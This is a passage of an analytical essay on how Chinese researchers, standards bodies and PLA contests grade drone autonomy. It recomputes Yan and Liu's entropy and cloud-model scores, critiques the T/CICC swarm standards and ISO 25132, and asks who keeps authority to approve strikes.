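H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three aircraft's shares. H is 1 if all three score equally, and it falls as their scores diverge. In the ordinary version of the method, an indicator's weight is proportional to 1 − H. The values for training are 0.88, 0.54 and 0.44, so H is about 0.960. The values for adaptation to the environment are 0.73, 0.61 and 0.55, so H is about 0.994. Training therefore gets over six times the weight of adaptation.

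That ratio shows only that these three aircraft differ more in training than in adaptation, not that training matters more to autonomy. If all three chose targets equally well or equally badly, the ordinary formula would give that ability no weight. Adding a fourth aircraft would change the weights used for the other three.

Yan and Liu object to the ordinary formula because, when every indicator's entropy H is close to 1, tiny differences in entropy become large differences in weight. They therefore give a less sensitive formula, in which an indicator's weight is proportional to the sum of all the entropies, plus 1, minus twice its own entropy. With 19 indicators, this formula can't give any indicator a weight above 19/325, or about 0.058. But the weight they publish for training is 0.0986. They probably used the ordinary formula, which gives about 0.10 when applied to their own table of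 values.

The last step uses game theory to combine the two sets of weights. Each set is treated as a player that chooses its own share of the mixture to bring the result as close as possible to its own weights. Solving two linear equations gives the Nash equilibrium. With the published weights, the data-based set gets a share of about 77 per cent and the expert set 23 per cent. The combined weight for training is therefore 0.23 × 0.0527 + 0.77 × 0.0986, or about 0.088. The equations always give the larger share to the more uneven set, so the data-based set gets more here because its weights are further apart, not because anyone judged them more reliable.

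### From scores to a level

Fifteen experts in unmanned combat then rate the aircraft itself on every indicator. For the first aircraft's ground-attack ability, their ratings run from 62 to 71 and average 64.8. Multiplying each of the 19 averages by its combined weight and adding the results gives the score:

| Group | Share of the weight (%) | Points towards the first aircraft's score |
|---|---|---|
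| Perception and detection | 22.2 | 13.6 |
| Planning and decision-making | 17.3 | 11.0 |
| Combat execution | 24.4 | 15.6 |
| Safety management | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Learning and evolution | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| Total | 100 (rounded) | 63.0 |

The total agrees with the published 63.0, which already falls in the band for level III. Yan and Liu want more than a band, though, because the boundary between two levels is vague and the experts disagree with each other. They use a "cloud model", which replaces each level with a bell-shaped curve. The centre of the curve is the midpoint of the band, and its width is the length of the band divided by 2√(2 ln 2), or about 2.355. For level III the centre is (50 + 75) / 2 = 62.5 and the width is 25 / 2.355 = 10.617. A score of x then belongs to level III to the degree

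exp(−(x − 62.5)² / (2 × 10.617²))

The curve equals 1 at its centre and exactly one half at 50 and 75. The divisor makes neighbouring curves cross at the boundary between levels, so a drone scoring 75 belongs equally to levels III and IV.

The aircraft's result is also a cloud, with a centre of 63.0, a width of 2.70 that reflects the spread of the experts' ratings, and a further 0.94 for uncertainty about that width. A computer draws random points from this cloud and averages the height of the level III curve at those points. The average can also be approximated by hand. The curve's height at 63.0 is 0.999. To account for the spread of the points, this is multiplied by about 10.617 / √(10.617² + 2.70² + 0.94²), or 0.966, which gives 0.96, as published.

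| Aircraft | Score | Level | Similarity to that level | Next closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.0 | III | 0.96 | II (0.07) |
| Second | 31.8 | II | 0.82 | I (0.21) |
| Third | 18.9 | I | 0.76 | II (0.23) |

The same approximation gives 0.81 for the second aircraft and 0.79 for the third, compared with the published 0.82 and 0.76. The differences are too small to affect the levels. The second aircraft's figure is 0.82 because its score lies some way from the middle of the level II band and the experts' ratings vary. The figures are not probabilities, so 0.82 does not mean there is an 18 per cent chance that the grade is wrong.

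Yan and Liu report that their method gave each of the three aircraft the same level as grey relational analysis and a Bayesian network did, and that it separates the levels more clearly.

### How much the result depends on the method

The weighting matters very little. A plain average of the first aircraft's 19 indicators is 63.2, and the experts' weights alone give 63.3. No set of weights could have changed its level, because the 19 averages run from 55.6 to 72.4, all within the level III band. The weights also could not have changed the ranking of the three aircraft, because in the table of indicator values the first beats the second and the second beats the third on all 19. The study has no hard case, such as a small drone with sophisticated software against a large, well-armed one with simple software. Agreement with the other two methods is weak support, since almost any method would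 put these aircraft in this order.

An aircraft's score can place it at a level whose description it does not fit. If the experts had given the first aircraft zero for all four planning and decision-making indicators, it would have lost 11 points under the same weights and scored 52.0. It would still be at level III, whose defining feature is planning in real time. Similarly, a lone aircraft that scored zero on networking and 95 on everything else would total 92, which is in the band for a fully autonomous swarm. Experts might prevent such results by keeping the descriptions in mind while rating, but the calculation does not rule them out. A minimum score for each group of indicators would be a simple fix.

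The ratings show what 15 specialists think and how far they agree. The first aircraft's survivability ratings range from 42 to 63, so the specialists clearly see it differently. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because experts who have all read the same brochure may give similar ratings even if none of them has seen the aircraft choose a target. The method also does not tie a rating of 64 to anything the aircraft must do, so two experts can mean different things by the same number.

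Simulation can establish more. A simulator can run the same jamming attack a thousand times against models of three aircraft and show which one loses its way least often. It can't show that the models match the real aircraft, or that a real enemy will jam in the way the programmers expected. Yan and Liu describe their results as accurate and credible, but they don't compare them with any mission the aircraft flew. They also criticise the American scales for neglecting whether a drone can do its task, though their own test doesn't measure that either.

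### Which aircraft these probably are

Yan and Liu call the aircraft UAV1, UAV2 and UAV3. The dimensions suggest that the aircraft are American, but Yan and Liu don't confirm this.

The first has a wingspan of 24 metres and a maximum take-off weight of 5,670 kilograms. This fits the MQ-9B, a longer-winged member of the Reaper family, but is too big for the original Reaper. The second, with a 17-metre wingspan, a weight of 1,633 kilograms and four missiles, resembles the Gray Eagle, the US Army's relative of the Predator. The third, at 14.8 metres and 1,020 kilograms with two missiles, resembles the Predator itself. Round figures in feet and nautical miles are a further clue. The ceilings of the first and third aircraft, 12,192 and 7,620 metres, are exactly 40,000 and 25,000 feet, and their ranges, 10,186 and 3,704 kilometres, are 5,500 and 2,000 nautical miles.

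If the inference is right, the experts were probably rating foreign machines from published figures and general knowledge, so the study is not evidence about how autonomous any Chinese aircraft is. The three levels in the results would also not reflect any difference in who decides when to fire, since, as far as is publicly known, American crews on the ground make that decision for all three types.

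### "Full autonomy" and the final decision

Unlike most engineers who write about levels, Yan and Liu say who has final authority. They quote an unsourced statement that no completely autonomous unmanned system exists and that all such systems are joint cognitive systems of people and machines. They argue that the core of human intelligence is value judgement. A machine can train on data and imitate human behaviour within certain rules, but in their view it can't develop human thought, imagination and judgement. They conclude that autonomy does not mean escaping human control, and that people keep the final power of decision even when a system reaches the highest level, "full autonomy" (全自主).

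It is uncertain what this statement means for a particular missile. The final decision might be the approval of each shot, a veto that an officer can use at any moment, or the order to launch the swarm. At level V the swarm makes strategic decisions, so the narrower meanings are hard to fit with the paper's table. If a person only decides to launch the swarm, and the swarm works out how to destroy the launchers along a road, that person has made the final decision only in a very loose sense.

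The statement also rests on a weak argument. Yan and Liu base human authority on a limit to what machines can do. Someone who believed that machines would one day make sound value judgements could accept the whole argument and still expect authority to pass to machines. An argument from responsibility would be stronger, because a drone can't answer to a court for an attack as a commander can, however good its judgement becomes.

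Yan and Liu's diagram of the drone's control structure includes labels for human decision and for confirming authority, but no indicator in their score corresponds to either. The closest indicators are understanding of instructions, which is about following an order, and human–machine fusion, which they place under learning. As with the ACL, a drone that must wait for an officer's approval would therefore get the same grade as an otherwise identical one that does not, unless an expert decided to mark one down.

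Combat equipment plays a large part in the calculation. Penetration of defences and ground attack carry 7.4 and 7.9 per cent of the weight, and tactical decisions carry 3.1 per cent, although Yan and Liu call planning and judgement the core of intelligent control. Payload, ceiling and the other basic parameters affect the score indirectly, through formulas for combat abilities that help to set the weights. The experts then rate the same abilities, including survivability. A better-armed drone that flies higher is therefore likely to be rated more autonomous, even if its software is no better.

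### Earlier and later scoring studies

This preference for equipment was stronger in the university's earlier work. Feng, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous capability evaluation of ground-attack UAV based on improved Hopfield neural network*, used four groups of abilities, leaving out learning, and set equipment parameters for five grades in each. For the highest grade of attack ability, a drone needs 16 weapon racks, missiles with a range of 3,000 kilometres and a hit rate of 98 per cent. For the lowest, it needs 4 racks, 120 kilometres and 85 per cent. The highest grade of computing ability requires 600 million instructions per second, which ordinary phone processors had passed years before. At least one row seems to be in reverse order, since it gives the top grade to a radar that resolves patches of 8 by 8 metres and the bottom grade to one that resolves 2 by 2, although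 smaller patches show more detail.

A Hopfield network is a small neural network that stores a few patterns and matches a new one to the stored pattern most like it. Here the stored patterns represent the levels, and the aircraft's parameters are the new pattern. The "improved" version removes connections that contribute little, which makes the network simpler and easier to build. Yan and Liu later objected that neural networks need a lot of data and that their results are hard to explain.

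The 2021 study has an early version of the five levels, and two of its differences from the 2023 version concern control. At level 3 in the 2021 version, a computer or person off the aircraft replans the mission and uploads the new plan, while the 2023 entry is only "route replanning". The top level changed from "swarm cooperation" (集群合作) in 2021 to "fully autonomous swarm" (全自主集群) in 2023. The 2023 labels are closer to full autonomy, even though that version states that people keep the final decision.

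Feng, Liu and Xie published two other studies in 2021. *Autonomous Capability Evaluation of Ground-Attacking UAVs Based on Gray Relational Analysis* uses a method that measures how closely a set of values follows a reference set for each level. Yan and Liu criticise this method because it tends to even out differences, so it separates neighbouring levels poorly. *Autonomous Capability Evaluation of Ground-Attack UAV Based on Cloud Model* applies an earlier cloud model and finds it more representative than the Hopfield network. In the cloud model paper, they write that the evaluation "determines the operational use of airborne equipment authority". The English is unclear, but it suggests that the grade should help decide how much the equipment on board may do, although permission is not among the things scored.

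The group later changed what it measures. Liu and Shao (2024), in *A Review on UAV Autonomous Combat Effectiveness Evaluation Techniques*, distinguish autonomous capability from autonomous combat effectiveness, which is whether a drone can use that capability to complete a set task under particular combat conditions. This partly answers the objection that a high score doesn't show that the aircraft can do the job. *Assessment of Autonomous Combat Effectiveness of Ground-Attack UAV* (Shao, Liu and Li, 2023) had already presented one method for measuring this effectiveness. It trained a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, and tuned it by repeatedly testing it on data left out of the training. Such a model learns from examples with known answers. If those answers come from expert ratings, the model will reproduce the experts' opinion faster but no more accurately.

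Other engineers have tried to improve the weights. In *An UAV Capability Evaluation Method based on Differential Entropy Weighting*, Wang, Yang and Yuan (2024) object that existing methods are too subjective, too sensitive to data and require too much computation. They combine comparisons between indicators with entropy and report more stable results. Yan and Liu's figures suggest that the larger problems are what the indicators measure and how anyone checks the ratings. Those problems are worst at levels IV and V, where Zhao and colleagues found that evaluators of swarms lack clear indicators and standards.

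### Levels that change during a mission

A score like 63.0 describes the aircraft and does not change during a mission. But Yan and Liu also hope that evaluation will provide a basis for adjusting a drone's autonomy during complex missions. For quick, rough assessments in emergencies, they select six indicators: situation awareness, perception of the surroundings, mission planning, tactical decisions, ground attack and human–machine fusion. A level recalculated during a mission determines what the drone is permitted to do, so it matters who may change it.

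Zou, Zhang and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University (2011), in *Evaluation algorithm for autonomy level based on multi-attribute decision making*, set an unmanned boat's autonomy level during navigation from the current situation and the user's preferences. They call this adjustable autonomy, and it relies on "mixed-initiative" interaction, in which either the person or the machine can take the lead. Multi-attribute decision making means scoring each option on several criteria, weighting the criteria and choosing the option with the highest total.

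The level can change when the user weighs safety and effort differently, as in this invented example. Remote control scores 9 for avoiding collisions and 2 for sparing the operator effort, while self-steering scores 5 and 9. On open water the user gives safety a weight of 0.3 and effort 0.7. Remote control then totals 4.1 and self-steering 7.8, so the boat steers itself. In a crowded harbour the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 7.6 and 5.8, and the operator takes over. The user chooses the level only indirectly, through the weights. Whoever sets the weights therefore has most of the control over the level, and this could be software that changes them as the harbour gets busier.

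The aircraft studies from Northwestern Polytechnical University are closer to weapons use, and a wrong attack matters more than a steering error. The method by Zhang and colleagues changes a combat drone's level during a fight and also takes account of the aircraft's health. In their simulations, it made good use of the drone's autonomy and reduced the burden on the people on the ground. The paper's English title refers to an "autonomous control level", but the Chinese title uses 控制权限, which means control authority or control permission. A Chinese reader would therefore expect a paper about who holds control, while an English reader would expect another capability scale.

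Damage to a drone could be a reason to give the operator either more control or less. If the damage makes the drone unreliable, more operator control seems sensible. But if the damage is to the radio link, the operator can't take control, and the drone has to finish the flight by itself. A rule of "more human control when something is wrong" therefore fails for the fault an enemy is most likely to have caused. Setting authority over flight and firing separately would solve much of this problem. When the link fails, the drone could gain full authority to fly home and lose its authority to fire.

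Litan, Xue and Song, in *The simulation of the human-machine partnership in UCAV operation*, give the most definite answer about who may change the level. In their design, an operator at the ground station can switch a task between human and machine during the mission, within the limits authorised for that task. The rules for switching depend on international obligations as well as on the aircraft's level of autonomy. A computer at the station helps the operator by combining data, assessing the situation and proposing plans.

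The design would let an officer have the patrol drone search the road by itself while a human controls the attack, provided the authorisation lists searching and attacking as separate tasks. If the authorisation covers "find and destroy launchers" as one task, a single switch gives the drone control of both.

Litan and colleagues also want one operator to supervise several aircraft, which is when the pressure to raise the autonomy level is greatest. An officer with one drone can look at each picture, but an officer with six may get three requests to fire within a minute. The obvious way to reduce the workload is to switch some of the drones to a higher level. The officer can still change the level, but no person will look at the shots those drones then take.

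## Levels of autonomy in published Chinese standards

An engineer can ignore a colleague's scale, but a manufacturer often has to follow a standard, because a regulator or buyer can make compliance a condition of sale. Chinese standards that apply to unmanned systems come in several kinds:

- National standards have the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended.
- Industry standards cover one sector, such as MH for civil aviation.
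- Group standards, with the prefix T/, come from associations and are voluntary, although a buyer can write one into a contract.
- National military standards, with the prefix GJB, cover equipment for the PLA. Many of them are unpublished.

GB 42590, the safety standard for civil drones, is mandatory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Standardization Development of Civil Drones*, explain that a light or small drone that loses its data link must be able to hover, return, land or open a parachute. Manufacturers had one year to sell stock made before the standard took effect, and the market regulator checks drones against nine of the standard's 17 requirements.

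Group standards have no such force, but in the *Interim Regulations on the Management of Unmanned Aircraft Flight* (2023) the State Council and Central Military Commission ask industry associations to use them for self-regulation. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Standardization Development of Low-altitude Economy Based on Standard Compilation*, counted 529 standards for civil low-altitude flying up to October 2025. Of these, 250 were group standards from about 70 associations, and only 75 were national. They found that some group standards duplicate or contradict each other, and that almost none of the 529 deal with AI-based autonomous flight or dense swarms.

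### Classes that are not autonomy levels

Several official Chinese gradings of drones use criteria other than autonomy. The 2023 regulations divide drones into micro, light, small, medium and large by performance figures. The Ministry of Transport's *Rules on the Safe Operation of Civil Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) sort flights into open, specific and certified operations by risk. A large drone that a pilot steers by radio can therefore be in a higher class than a small one that plans its own route.

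Two national standards have titles that seem closer to the subject. Zhao and colleagues list GB/T 35018, a 2018 standard on the classification and grading of civil unmanned aircraft systems, but don't say what its grades are based on. GB/T 44166, *Flight test requirements for autonomous capability* (2024), applies to medium and large civil fixed-wing drones. Such requirements can set a pass mark for each function without ranking aircraft on a scale, so the title doesn't show that the standard contains levels.

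### Three grades for a swarm

The group standard T/CICC 02007, *Effectiveness evaluation* (2025), contains a scored scale. Its drafters came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies, including the drone maker Ziyan. The standard is part of a series on cooperative awareness, decision-making and control in unmanned systems, which the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, issued on 29 September 2025. The series runs from *Terminology* (2025) to *Verification testing* (2025).

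Evaluators measure a group of unmanned systems on awareness, decision-making, planning and movement, and combine the results into a score from 0 to 1. The score determines the grade:

| Grade | Score | Awareness | Decisions and planning | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple intelligence (简单智能) | 0–0.35 | Senses its surroundings and recognises simple actions | Breaks down basic tasks, plans paths in simple surroundings | Keeps formation without collisions inside the group |
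| Group cooperation (群体协作) | 0.35–0.75 | Identifies stationary targets and judges intent in simple surroundings | Allocates some tasks, replans to a limited extent | Also avoids stationary obstacles and regroups after losses |
| Group intelligence (群体智能) | 0.75–1.0 | Identifies moving targets and judges intent in complex surroundings | Plans far ahead, replans well, resolves complex conflicts | Also avoids moving obstacles |

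A group of patrol drones would therefore need only the middle grade to identify a parked launcher, but the top grade to identify a moving one. A strong result for formation flying can compensate for a weak one for identifying targets, as in Yan and Liu's scores.

The standard applies to unmanned systems in general, but the institute wrote it with combat in mind. One measurement is the share of threat assessments that the system gets right. The institute gives 0.8 as an example of the minimum that standards usually set before a system can go into combat. Another measurement is how often the system correctly infers whether an enemy is attacking, defending, retreating or feinting, which the institute calls a watershed for intelligence.

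Some of the measurements could mislead a weapons buyer. The formula for identification accuracy divides correct answers, for both targets and non-targets, by all answers. Suppose the drones pass 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. They find 8 of the launchers and mistake 12 lorries for launchers. Their accuracy is (8 + 978) / 1,000, or 98.6 per cent, yet 12 of the 20 vehicles they would attack are lorries. The institute has a better measure for warnings, the share that turn out to be real, but it does not ask for the same figure for targets. In this example, that figure would be 40 per cent.

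The introduction to the movement tests lists "target attack" among the things they cover, but there is no formula for attack itself. The indicators that follow are the accuracy of the flight path, the stability of the aircraft and the timing of its actions.

### Why two laboratories could disagree

The institute's weighting method is a variant of the entropy method that Yan and Liu used. Experts first rank the indicators by importance. The data then determine how far apart the weights are, but only where the order in the data matches the experts' ranking.

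For example, experts might rank detection first, identification second and data fusion third, while the data-based weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Detection gets twice the weight of identification, in line with the data-based weights. Fusion has a higher data-based weight than identification, but the experts rank it lower, so the two get equal weights. The final weights are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. This is a sensible way to stop an unimportant indicator from dominating merely because the results on it vary.

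The formula needs at least two sets of results, from different groups or different missions, and the choice of sets affects the weights, as in Yan and Liu's study. The institute also asks evaluators to convert every measurement to a scale from 0 to 1. This is easy for a detection rate but not for a response time, because the institute doesn't specify how many seconds score 0 and how many score 1. Two laboratories could therefore test the same drones properly and give them different grades.

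The standard also shows signs of haste. Its formula for replanning response time swaps the definitions of the start and end times, so following it literally gives a negative number. An evaluator would notice the error, but a standard is partly meant to save evaluators from making their own corrections.

### Approval in the evaluation standard

T/CICC 02007 has no measurement of how much people do and no step at which a person must confirm a strike.

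Waiting for an officer's approval could even lower the timing score. The timing indicator is 1 minus the ratio of the total deviation from the planned times to the sum of those times. Suppose a drone should act 100, 200 and 300 seconds into a mission, and the last action is a missile launch that an officer takes 30 seconds to approve. The indicator falls to 1 − 30/600, or 0.95. It would be 1 if the planners had allowed for the approval time, but the institute doesn't tell them to do so.

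### Weapons and takeover in the planning standard

T/CICC 02005, *Autonomous planning* (2025), has no grades of autonomy. It covers software that turns orders from a decision-making module into routes for aircraft, ground vehicles or surface vessels. Weapons are classed as payloads, and designers must describe a mounted weapon's function, operation and limits so that the planner can match it to a task. The example objectives are assembly points, observation points and points along a patrol route, not targets for attack.

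Another clause is closer to choosing targets. It requires the planner to rank objectives by their value, how soon they might escape and how much they matter to the opponent's network, and to update the ranking as conditions change. A launcher about to enter a tunnel could therefore rank above one parked in a field. If the drones then attack in that order without human approval, the planner has in effect selected the targets.

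The word "confirmation" (确认) appears several times in the standard. In one clause, a drone confirms that it has received an instruction, and in another, drones confirm with each other which one gives way. The only confirmation that involves a person is for handing over control, and the word never refers to a person approving a strike.

People can also change the mission through the human–machine interface, and software can change it through the decision-making module. The planner treats a new order from either as a "task event" that may trigger a new plan. If the drones lose communication with the rest of the system, they use a consensus algorithm to agree on whether to replan. If they can't find a workable plan in time, they automatically stop, return or self-destruct, depending on the type and severity of the problem. The institute doesn't require anyone to approve the self-destruction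 of an armed drone, which could endanger people below.

The standard requires a manual takeover channel, both remote and on site. When someone takes over, the system must pause automatic replanning, show the current situation and confirm the transfer. But pausing replanning does not necessarily stop an attack that has already begun, and the clause contains no separate abort command. The institute also lists communication failure among the emergencies that takeover is for. In that case, on-site takeover might work for a ground vehicle that has stopped near friendly troops, but not for a drone 200 kilometres away.

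These two standards don't show whether the whole series has a rule on approving strikes. Such a rule would fit better in the part on intelligent decision-making, T/CICC 02004, or under the autonomy requirements in *Overall architecture* (2025).

The published standards don't settle what the PLA requires. The PLA could put a rule about approval in a GJB standard, in the technical requirements of a contract or in operational orders, and outsiders might see none of these. The absence of a military scale from the public record therefore doesn't show whether the PLA has one, or whether such a scale would deal with authority better than the published ones do.

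### ISO's levels of automation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25132, which classifies levels of automation in flight control for uncrewed aircraft and sets out the roles of human and machine for different flight functions. It does not specify how to build those functions. This description comes from the scope on the comment page for BSI's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, the British edition of the draft. The scope does not include the number of levels.

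DIN, the German standards body, says the project began on 18 September 2024 and belongs to a working group on drone subsystems. The draft came out in May 2026. ISO's consultation in Finland (2026) ran until 23 July, and DIN's own (2026) until 13 August. The document was still a draft international standard at that stage, so national bodies could comment on it and ISO could change it before publication.

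The draft's German title uses "Autonome Flugkontroll-Level" (autonomous flight control levels), while its English title uses "levels of automation". The German wording may come from an earlier name for the project. "Automation" is the more precise word for a scale that describes how human and machine share the flying.

The catalogue entries do not name the country that proposed ISO 25132. China is active in the ISO subcommittee responsible for the standard. Zhao and colleagues report that, although the American National Standards Institute holds the secretariat, China nominated more than 50 experts and led the work on the subcommittee's standards roadmap. That makes a Chinese proposal plausible, but it isn't evidence that China leads ISO 25132.

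### Flying and firing

A civil scale of this kind is designed to establish who flies the aircraft and who takes over when something goes wrong. An armed drone raises these questions too, but also others:

| Moment in the patrol | What a flight-control level covers | What a weapon also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The drone searches the road | Who steers and avoids other aircraft | Who decides which kinds of vehicle count as targets |
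| It finds a possible launcher | Who changes the route for a closer look | Who selects this vehicle and who approves the attack |
| Something goes wrong | Who takes over the flying, and how quickly | Who can abort the attack, and until what moment |
| Nobody answers | Whether the drone hovers, lands or returns | Whether the drone holds its fire |

Human takeover works best when there is a visible problem. If the drone drifts off course or an engine overheats, the system can raise an alarm and a pilot can respond. But an attack on the wrong lorry may involve no such fault. The drone flies smoothly, the link works and the missile goes exactly where the software sends it, so an officer who waits for an alarm won't stop the attack.

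Automating the flying can still help. An officer who doesn't have to steer has more time to study the picture of the lorry.

ISO's approach of assigning roles for each function would suit a weapon better than the single score in T/CICC 02007. A standard could treat selecting, approving and aborting as functions and state who performs each. Compliance would be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could show the drones a thousand simulated launchers, withhold approval every time and count the missiles they fire. Firing even one should count as a failure, whatever the drones score on other tests.

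## Tests, competitions and claims about actual systems

Few autonomy ratings of actual Chinese systems have been published. The clearest is in Zhao Xu's 2017 foreword to an issue of the journal *Science & Technology Review* on autonomous drone control. Zhao is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former chief engineer of a test station at an Air Force test and training base. He judged that flight control systems had "basically" reached part of level 6 on the ACL, the US Air Force's autonomy scale for unmanned aircraft.

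As evidence, Zhao Xu said the systems could diagnose a faulty component and reconfigure themselves around it, and could replan a route on board in real time. The Pentagon's 2005 chart puts these abilities at levels 3 and 4, and defines level 6 as tactical replanning by a group. Zhao added that such flight control can support tactical cooperation within a swarm, which is closer to level 6, but he cited no flight in which a group did this. He also named no aircraft, so he may have been grading the best technology available anywhere rather than Chinese equipment in service.

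The grade gives little information about what operators did. In the same foreword, Zhao Xu described existing drone systems as centred on the ground station, and expected this to change once drones could judge for themselves how to carry out a task. A flight control system could therefore meet part of level 6 while people on the ground still ran the mission.

### Later self-assessments

The 2017 grade is now mainly of historical interest, and two recent reviews of drone technology offer no newer one. Duan Haibin of Beihang University, who organised the 2017 issue, led the review *Looking Back at Drone Highlights of 2025* (Duan, Mei and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the GJ-11 stealth drone flew publicly in formation with the J-20 fighter for the first time, and calls this a proof of concept for crewed and uncrewed aircraft that scout and strike together. But a formation flight looks much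 the same whether the drone steers itself, follows commands from the fighter or has a pilot on the ground.

Duan and colleagues are more specific about laboratory work. They report that drones from Shanghai Jiao Tong University flew through forest at 20 metres per second using only their onboard sensors, and that a University of Hong Kong drone inspected six steep slopes. These descriptions are more useful than "part of level 6" because they specify the task and the surroundings. The review ends with a list of unsolved engineering problems, including drones that have "intelligence without wisdom" (有智无慧).

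*Low-Altitude Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Technology* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers drones that fly below 1,000 metres and treats the move from remote control to autonomous flight in complex surroundings as unfinished. Buildings and tunnels block satellite signals, and controllers that learn by trial and error need a lot of training data and are hard to make reliably safe. This doesn't contradict Zhao Xu's grade, because a drone that can replan its route in open sky may still fail in a street. ALFUS, the American three-axis framework, accounts for this difference with its axis for environmental complexity.

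In a 2023 notice, the PLA said its defences against drone swarms suffered from "low autonomy and intelligence levels", poor handling of multiple targets and slow responses. The notice announced a contest to solve these problems, so the PLA had some reason to stress them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the notice in a survey of PLA competitions.

### The Army's ground-robot contests

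The best-known Chinese trials of ground robots are the Army's Kuayue Xianzu (跨越险阻) contests, which translators call "Crossing Obstacles" or "Overcoming Obstacles". They began in 2014. The Diplomat's *The PLA's AI Competitions* (2020), by an analyst at a US Air Force research institute, quotes a PLA officer who explained that the original contest should "verify autonomous vehicles' battlefield adaptability". The tasks have since become more military:

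| Contest | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Battlefield tasks in open country, urban search and reconnaissance, mountain transport |
| 2018 | Autonomous driving, reconnaissance, joint air–ground blockade, mountain transport, strikes |
| 2020, postponed to 2021 | 15 ground events, including assault, patrol, underground search, and reconnaissance and strikes by swarms, plus events on water |
| 2023 | A full-scenario contest, a contest for new concepts and an algorithm contest |

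In 2016, 22 teams reached the final of the Chinese army's unmanned ground system challenge, and the winners of its five groups included the PLA Military Transportation University and the Sunward Equipment Group, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize unmanned ground system challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016*. Two years later, 136 teams from 61 organisations took part, according to a defence ministry figure reported in *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018) on the blog Asymmetric Dialogue. Private companies were the largest group, with 26 of the 61 organisations.

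Competition results don't establish a vehicle's level of autonomy. The Longma II, an off-road vehicle, won the mountain transport event in 2018, but its suspension could have contributed as much as its software. Popular Science's *China's Army Hosts An Autonomous Robot Contest* describes one category in 2016 as "highly autonomous" cars, but doesn't explain how anyone measured their autonomy. The category included converted civilian SUVs and a tracked vehicle called SMART 1.

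Judging autonomy from such a contest requires knowing whether operators could take over and how many points they lost for doing so. Neither the official notice nor the news reports include this. In China Military's *PLA Army to host "Crossing Obstacles 2020" land-based unmanned system competition* (2020), the Army refers entrants to its procurement website and a separate competition guide, where such rules would normally be.

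### How civilian contests penalise intervention

Organisers of civilian contests publish more detail, and under their rules scores depend heavily on what counts as "intervention". In one contest at the World Robot Conference, robots move through a mock-up of a ruined building with sandbags, piles of bricks, loose boards, steps and side slopes. Judges score each obstacle separately, and a robot gets no points for an obstacle if a person intervenes.

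The rules for the preliminary round let operators watch the whole course and control the robots, so "intervention" probably means physical help, such as lifting a robot off a brick. If so, an operator could steer a robot over every obstacle by remote control and still record no interventions, and a clean run would not show autonomy. A clean run is also weak evidence of reliability, because each team gets only one attempt at the obstacle course. A robot that fails at one obstacle in ten would have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of clearing five in a row.

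A student drone contest in Hunan province separates manual from autonomous flight more clearly. Teams fly through rings, follow a line on the ground, cross an area with obstacles and land. In one edition of the rules, manual flights are marked out of 50 and autonomous flights out of 100, so the score combines performance with autonomy. If marks rise in proportion to the share of the course completed, an autonomous drone that completes 60 per cent of it scores higher than a pilot who flies all of it perfectly.

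Autonomous landing is one task the Hunan organisers do define well. The drone must start the procedure at a marked point away from the landing area and then recognise the area without help, so a team can't steer it to a spot directly above the pad and count the descent as autonomous. The 2026 rules keep this condition and still give different marks for manual and autonomous completion.

A more military youth contest gives no credit for autonomy. The Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics (2025) ran it with guidance from several state bodies, including a department of the Central Military Commission. In one event, contestants carry a drone to a launch point and steer it by fibre-optic cable into fixed and moving targets. Judges score the hit rate and the time taken, so a skilled pilot with a simple drone could win.

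### Contests with swarms, strikes and boats

The Air Force's contests resemble an attack more closely. Its Engineering University, where Yan and Liu developed their scoring method, hosted a drone contest in 2018 that drew about 100 teams. According to The Diplomat, the tasks included recognising several targets, striking targets, avoiding collisions autonomously and fighting two against two. The Air Force also has a separate contest for swarms, and reportedly gives the winning technologies priority in its early equipment research.

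A strike task can leave out much of the decision to strike, as in a 2023 contest called "Game of Huashan", whose rules CSET summarises. Small swarms had to attack stationary and moving targets, intercept opponents and surround them, and their algorithms received the targets' positions in real time. If the patrol drone similarly received the coordinates of every launcher on the road, it would still have to work out how to reach them and which drone should attack which launcher, but it wouldn't have to tell a launcher from a lorry.

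In the Air Force's "Tianxing Cup", 306 teams entered algorithms that fought each other in simulated one-against-one combat at medium and short range. No person took part in the fights, so they count as fully out of the loop on the loop scale. But that classification reflects the contest format, and a winning algorithm could later fly in an aircraft whose weapons need a human command.

The PLA announced a contest for unmanned boats in 2023, open to universities, research institutes and private companies. A cross-domain contest planned for 2025 has a track for groups of boats, which must coordinate their decisions in real time under mission constraints. CSET's summaries of these contests describe coordination and trajectory planning but do not report how often people had to take over. Such a count would be most useful for judging the boats if the organisers also recorded the reason for each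 takeover, since an operator might step in because of a software fault, heavy traffic or caution.

### Weapons that makers describe as autonomous

Weapons makers have a commercial reason to call their products autonomous, and the word can refer to almost any function. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, reports that the designer of the GJ-1, an armed reconnaissance drone, called it "highly intelligent" and able to land autonomously in unexpected conditions. This claim concerns landing, not attack. Kania also cites a missile designer at CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, who expected future cruise missiles to have a very high level of autonomy. Commanders would be able to control them in real time, fire them without further control, or give them more tasks in flight. The same missile could therefore be under close human control or almost none, depending on the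 launch.

Ziyan, which helped draft the 2025 evaluation standard for swarms, makes the Blowfish, a helicopter drone that can carry weapons. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, warned that Chinese makers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including targeted strikes. He named no company or model, but Kania thinks he may have meant a Ziyan weapon. The Blowfish is therefore a plausible candidate, though not a confirmed one.

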